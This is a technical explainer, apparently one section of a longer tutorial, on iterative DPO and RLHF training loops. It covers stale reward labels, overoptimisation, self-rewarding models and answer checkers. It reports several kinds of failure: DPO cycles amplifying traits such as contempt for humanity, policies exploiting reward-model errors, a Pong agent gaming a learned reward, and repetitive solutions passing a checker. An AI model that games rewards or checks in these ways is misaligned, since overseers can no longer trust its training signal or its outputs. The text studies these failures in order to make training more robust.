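The experiment first used DPO on 100 examples to give Qwen3-4B-Instruct a trait, such as superstitious optimism, a mystical tone or contempt for humanity. Each later cycle used 40 to 160 new preference pairs, in which the preferred response always came from the latest model and the rejected one from the initial model. No labeller judged quality, so the experiment imitates users who like each new model better than the initial one. GPT-4o-mini then scored the responses for the trait and for coherence.

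When each cycle continued from the latest weights, superstitious optimism and the mystical tone grew over the cycles, in some runs to an extreme. Contempt for humanity grew moderately, and the tendency to give harmful advice hardly increased. Coherence scores mostly stayed high, which makes the problem easy to miss, but in one example the sentences had become much shorter by the fourth cycle. The optimism also grew when the rejected responses came from the model of two cycles earlier.

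When each cycle restarted from the initial model, the trait's growth mostly disappeared. The one exception used a constant learning rate and a large dataset per cycle, and even there the trait stopped growing after the second cycle.

This result does not isolate the starting weights, because the reference was always the model from which the cycle started. Restarting restored both. A short calculation suggests that the reference was not the main reason for the difference. For pairs built this way, the policy that minimises the DPO loss exactly is

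$$\pi_{t+1} \propto \pi_{\text{ref}} \left(\frac{\pi_t}{\pi_0}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

At $\beta = 0.4$, the largest value in the study, each exact cycle would multiply the log ratio between the latest and initial models by 3.5 when training continues and by 2.5 when it restarts, so the trait would grow either way. But each cycle had only 20 to 80 updates, which limits how far the model can move from its starting point. Continued training adds up these movements across cycles, while restarting discards them. The exception with more data and a constant learning rate fits this explanation. Longer cycles might therefore amplify traits even with restarts.

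Continuing from the latest weights does not by itself cause amplification. Roe and colleagues also trained a model repeatedly to imitate its own documents without restarting, and found no significant amplification. They attribute the difference to DPO's contrast between responses, which pushes the model away from its initial behaviour in every cycle, whereas imitation only copies the previous model imperfectly. The experiments used small models and datasets for DPO, and only 12 test questions per trait.

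Restarting each round from the original model makes the offline data off-policy from the first update, because the latest model wrote the responses. The mismatch grows with every round as the sampling policy moves further from the fixed starting point. Tang and colleagues found that a starting model learned little from pairs written entirely by a much better policy. Each round also has to repeat the progress of earlier ones, which takes more training as that progress accumulates. Roe and colleagues recommend limiting how many DPO cycles build on one another, which would allow occasional restarts instead of one in every round.

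## Where the labels come from and how they go stale

Restarting the weights or fixing the reference limits what a model carries from one round to the next, but only the labeller can add information about what people prefer. In many recipes, the labeller is a reward model trained before the first round, so the labels for each round's new responses are still based on the same old human judgements.

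Let $r^*$ stand for people's true preferences, $D$ for everything the reward model learned from, and $L_t$ for the labels it gives in round $t$. Once $D$ is known, these labels depend only on the model's outputs and on chance, so

$$I(r^*;\, L_1, \dots, L_T \mid D) = 0,$$

where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. Thirty rounds of such labels reveal no more about people than $D$ already did. They can still improve the policy, because they show how the reward model scores its current answers.

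*Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) sets a stricter standard for online learning, in which the true source of preferences labels new responses in every batch. *Reinforcement Learning in the Era of LLMs* (2023) describes RLHF as online in principle but offline in practice, because asking people to judge every response usually costs too much.

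| Labeller | New information about preferences in later rounds | Main weakness as the policy changes |
|---|---|---|
| People, in every round | Yes | Cost, and harder choices between similar answers |
| Reward model trained once | No | Unfamiliar responses, with the same errors each round |
| Reward model retrained on new human labels | Yes | Responses beyond the latest labelled ones |
| The model itself | No | The writer and the judge share their errors |
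| Answer checker | Yes, about final answers | Correct answers with bad reasoning or text |

### Old judgements and new responses

An old label usually remains true. In round 2 of the blue sky example, response B is still better than response D, but the model now rarely writes anything like D, so the reward model has to compare good answers with slightly better ones. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) explains that reward models can become miscalibrated at high rewards because they learned from the initial model's outputs, which mostly had low rewards.

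A simple calculation shows how two changes make the labels worse. Suppose the true quality of the responses to a prompt has a standard deviation of $q$, and the reward model adds an independent error with a standard deviation of $e$. If both follow a normal distribution, the chance that it ranks a random pair correctly is

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{\pi}\arcsin\frac{q}{\sqrt{q^2+e^2}}.$$

When the reward model picks the best of several responses, its error accounts on average for $e^2/(q^2+e^2)$ of the winner's lead over a typical response. The values of $q$ and $e$ below are invented.

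| Situation | q | e | Pairs ranked correctly | Share of the lead due to error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First round | 1 | 0.5 | 85% | 20% |
| Later round, responses closer in quality | 0.5 | 0.5 | 75% | 50% |
| Later round, responses also unfamiliar | 0.5 | 1 | 65% | 80% |

New human labels can lower $e$, but they can't make the responses differ more in quality.

*RLHF Workflow* presents new data as a way to reduce the problem of unfamiliar responses. If the reward model is frozen, new data reduces the problem for the policy but not for the reward model that labels the responses. For example, Tang and colleagues tested an online learner whose labels came from a model fitted to the original pairs. Its win rate eventually fell as the KL divergence grew, as the offline learner's did.

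### Labels collected only at the start

The problem is older than RLHF for language models. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots from comparisons of short video clips. Normally the agent acted while labellers compared clips of its behaviour and a reward predictor trained on all the comparisons so far. In one variant, all the comparisons came from the beginning of training.

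That variant performed poorly. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and kept up extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence. The predictor had captured only part of the true reward, probably because an untrained agent often loses points and seldom wins them. The comparisons in this test came from the true game score instead of from people, so wrong labels can't explain the failure.

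A language model is less prone to this failure because it starts out competent and usually has a KL penalty that keeps it near its starting point. Christiano and colleagues' agents started from random behaviour and maximised only the predicted reward. Their standard method also needed labels less often as training went on, collecting comparisons at about half the rate once training had run twice as long.

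### Weekly labels at Anthropic

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that their reward models became less reliable at high scores, and attributed this to a shortage of data there. They responded with the weekly relabelling cycle described earlier. In each cycle, they collected comparisons of the best available policy's responses, added them to the existing comparisons, and trained new reward models and policies on the mixture. RLHF makes a policy's responses less varied, so they deployed several versions of the policy to the crowdworkers at once.

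People clearly preferred the resulting model to one trained without the new data, but its training also used about 20% more data and better settings. So Bai and colleagues ran a controlled test with two 52-billion-parameter models, each trained on about 44,000 comparisons with the same settings. One used only comparisons from the first stage of data collection. The other drew equally on that stage, on responses selected by an early reward model, and on responses from the updated policies. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second model.

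This is good evidence that newer comparisons are more useful than the same number of old ones. The test doesn't show whether the benefit came from the new judgements or from the better responses, because the new data introduced both at once. The runs also differed in their training prompts, many of which came from the comparisons.

Labelling became harder as the responses improved. The final reward model, trained on all the data, predicted 74% of the crowdworkers' choices on the first kind of data, 70% on the second and 67% on the third. So even a reward model with up-to-date training labels less accurately in later rounds.

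Fresh labels also help only if crowdworkers are asked a useful question. For harmful requests, the crowdworkers chose the *more* harmful of two responses, which showed what to avoid but little about what a thoughtful reply would look like. Some early policies gave the same exaggerated advice to seek professional help in response to any mildly sensitive question. More labels of this kind would not have corrected them, and Bai and colleagues planned to ask for the best response instead.

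### Four rounds with a retrained reward model

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) compared ways of updating the reward model and the policy. A reward model with 7 billion parameters stood in for human labellers. In each of four rounds, the latest policy, with 410 million parameters, wrote two responses to each of 1,000 instructions, and the 7B model ranked them. A smaller reward model, with 70 or 160 million parameters, learned from these rankings, and PPO then trained the policy against it for 6,000 steps. Wolf and colleagues used the 7B model to score the policy on 2,000 other instructions, and repeated nearly every setting eight times.

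After a single round, the true score (the 7B model's) fell below zero once the KL divergence from the initial model passed about 200. By the fourth round, with labels from every round and a policy restarted from the initial model, the small reward model's scores were much closer to the true ones. The table summarises the results of varying one part of the procedure at a time.

| Choice | Options | Result |
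|---|---|---|
| Labels for the reward model | All rounds, an equal sample from each round, or the latest round only | All rounds worked best, and sampling was slightly better than the latest round |
| Reward for the policy | Latest reward model, average or lowest score of all models, or a model with averaged weights | Little difference with 70M models, but the average and lowest scores improved greatly at 160M |
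| Starting policy | Initial model, latest policy, or a blend | The initial model was safest |

Pooling the labels from every round helped most at KL divergences between 50 and 200. Much of this advantage may come from the amount of data, because by the fourth round the pooled dataset was four times as large as the others. Sampling from every round without increasing the total helped only slightly. The old labels were clearly still useful, but the simulated labeller's preferences never changed. Human standards can shift between rounds, and old and new labels could then contradict each other.

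Improvements became small after about three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained in every version. The average scores of the small reward model and the 7B model moved closer together, but their score distributions still diverged when the policy moved far from its starting point. Retraining corrects the reward model on responses that the policy has already produced, but the next policy can produce responses unlike them.

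Wolf and colleagues compare a successful end to the process with a "performatively stable" reward model, which would stay the same if it were retrained on the responses it had led the policy to write. A known theorem guarantees fast convergence to such a model, but only if small changes in the reward model cause small changes in the responses, which is generally not the case with PPO.

The KL penalty affects how badly the loop breaks. If training found the exact optimum at the experiment's setting of $\beta = 0.0001$, a change of 0.001 in the reward gap between two responses would multiply their odds by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. At $\beta = 0.1$, the same change would shift the odds by about 1%. The experiment was therefore a severe test, and loops with a stronger penalty should be more stable.

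The choice of starting policy for each round had the largest effect. When each round continued from the latest policy, the policy overoptimised again in the second round, and its average true score didn't rise above zero in the third or fourth. Its responses had probably become too uniform for further training to improve. Blending the weights of the previous round's starting and final policies gave steady progress on average, but the worst runs didn't recover. Restarting from the initial model avoided the problem but limited how much each round could build on the last.

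### What applies to DPO

Iterative DPO often uses a separate reward model as the labeller, even though DPO doesn't train its policy against one. The advice to retrain on all available labels applies directly to this reward model, because it has to rank both old and new kinds of response.

Whether the policy should also train on all the old pairs is less clear. It can learn more from pairs that resemble its current outputs, and in Tang and colleagues' experiments, shuffling the pairs removed most of the benefit of online data. But Tsai and colleagues found that leaving out older pairs lowered performance. With Zephyr, Chen and colleagues' implicit-reward method worked best when half the pairs came from the original dataset. Those pairs were also the only ones with labels from outside the model.

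If people label every batch and DPO trains directly on their choices, there is no separate reward model to go stale, and each round updates the implicit reward with the new judgements. But a thousand human choices then provide only a thousand pairs, whereas a reward model trained on those choices can label any number of further responses.

A faulty reward model probably does damage more slowly in iterative DPO than in PPO. In PPO, the reward model scores new responses as the policy changes, so the policy can exploit an error more with every update. In a DPO round, the reward model scores only responses sampled before training. The policy can learn to exploit an error that appears in those samples, but the reward model doesn't score new ways of exploiting it until the next round. The policy may still drift during the round towards responses that haven't been scored.

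Recovery from a bad round could be at least as hard with DPO. A policy that writes nearly the same response every time gives the labeller little to compare, and training on pairs of very similar responses can make both responses less likely. Roe and colleagues' DPO experiments also support restarting from the initial model, because doing so mostly stopped a model's quirks from growing.

### When the model labels its own responses

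Yuan and colleagues found that a self-judging model can become a better judge as it trains. However, it gets no new information from people. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran the self-rewarding method for four rounds on Llama 3.1 8B in *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, with GPT-4o as the final judge.

| Round | AlpacaEval 2 (length-controlled) | Average length (characters) | Arena-Hard | School mathematics (GSM8K) |
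|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 8.7% | 1,324 | 6.3 | 53.0% |
| 1 | 13.3% | 1,567 | 6.7 | 53.2% |
| 2 | 17.0% | 1,789 | 7.7 | 54.6% |
| 3 | 17.5% | 1,865 | 9.4 | 54.9% |
| 4 | 19.9% | 1,882 | 8.8 | 55.0% |

Progress slowed but did not collapse, and the drop in the Arena-Hard score in the last round is within the margin of error. Over the four rounds, responses became 42% longer, while the mathematics score rose by only two points.

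Wang and colleagues attribute the slowdown to the preferred and rejected responses becoming too similar. They prove that the direction of the DPO update vanishes as the model's internal representations of the two responses converge. GPT-4o-mini also scored the pairs, and the gap between the two scores shrank to a ninth of its original size. But the gap also narrows when training succeeds, because the worst response improves along with the best. The narrowing becomes a problem when the judge can no longer rank the pair.

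Their remedy takes the rejected response from the initial model when that model's worst answer scores lower than the current model's. It also trains a temporary model one step ahead and uses its best answer as the chosen response when that answer scores higher than the current model's best. Two rounds with both changes raised the length-controlled win rate to 27.9%, using about as much computation as four ordinary rounds. Four rounds with only the first change reached 25.7%, but the last round added just one point, so progress still levelled off, only later. This kind of pairing may also amplify quirks, since it resembles the pairing that did so in Roe and colleagues' experiments.

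The judge's accuracy seems to matter a great deal. When Wang and colleagues replaced self-judging with an outside 6-billion-parameter judge, performance stayed about the same. A 13-billion-parameter judge from the same family improved both the ordinary method and their own.

Small models can be poor judges. In *Just Say What You Want*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024) had Mistral 7B grade its own responses to about 60,000 prompts, and roughly 80% received four points out of five. If each of four responses independently had an 80% chance of that grade, all four would tie on 41% of prompts. Their alternative uses no judge and instead asks the model for one response that deserves ten out of ten and another that deserves three, with the lower target rising to five and then nine in later rounds. This assumes, without checking each pair, that the model can produce the requested difference in quality.

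Chen and colleagues also tested having each model grade its own responses using a written prompt. Zephyr's length-controlled win rate rose from 12.7% to 15.4% in the first round and fell to 14.1% in the second. Its uncorrected win rate rose from 10.7% to 17.8% in the first round and hardly changed in the second. Llama 3 improved in both rounds, from 18.2% to 20.3% and then 21.8%. Chen and colleagues suspect that whole-number grades are too coarse to separate good responses.

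### Confidence without correctness

A model might also favour its own style more strongly in every round. None of these experiments measures that directly, but theory shows how it could happen. In *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, where the reward is the model's own log probability, the main theorem bounds only how often the final model is unsure of its most likely response. A model that always writes the same wrong answer would satisfy this bound.

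Majority voting can fail in the same way. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that if the most common answer among a model's samples counts as correct, training drives that answer's probability towards 1, even if it is wrong. Suppose a model gives a wrong answer 60% of the time and the right one 40%. A majority vote among 15 samples then picks the wrong answer 79% of the time. If training raises the wrong answer's probability to 70%, the vote picks it 95% of the time.

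Collapse of this kind can be hard to reverse. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) trained a small Qwen model to answer multiple-choice questions, using agreement among its own answers as the reward. The model mostly settled on the same letter for different questions. In some settings, an exploration bonus that prevented collapse in a model whose answers still varied was too weak to reverse it in a model that had already collapsed. These runs used PPO on single-letter answers, so they may exaggerate the risk for longer text. But iterative DPO would receive the same wrong labels if it treated the majority answer as preferred.

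### Answer checkers

If the reference answers are right, a program that compares final answers with them doesn't become less accurate from round to round as the policy changes. It isn't trained on data that new responses could differ from, and its labels don't depend on the model's confidence.

The supply of useful pairs can still run out. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$, the chance that $K$ samples include both a correct and an incorrect solution is

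$$1 - p^K - (1-p)^K.$$

If the model solves a problem with probability $p$, the chance that eight samples include both a correct and an incorrect answer to form a preference pair is 99% at $p = 0.5$, 34% at $p = 0.95$ and 8% at $p = 0.99$. Later rounds therefore need harder problems or more samples, even though the labels remain accurate.

A checker can also miss faults it wasn't built to detect. In one run, *Stop Summation* (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics with an answer checker and a learned model that scored the reasoning steps, doubling the weight of the step scores. For 360 updates, none of the solutions marked correct was highly repetitive. Then a few long, repetitive solutions passed the checker, and training collapsed within five updates. The learned scores may have contributed, so the run doesn't isolate the checker's effect. A DPO dataset could also contain such solutions,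 but developers can look for repetition in a finished batch before they train on it.

Training within a round is offline even with a perfect checker. If the model starts dropping minus signs halfway through a round, the checker can't reject those solutions until the next round, when new solutions are sampled. The length of this delay depends on the sync interval.
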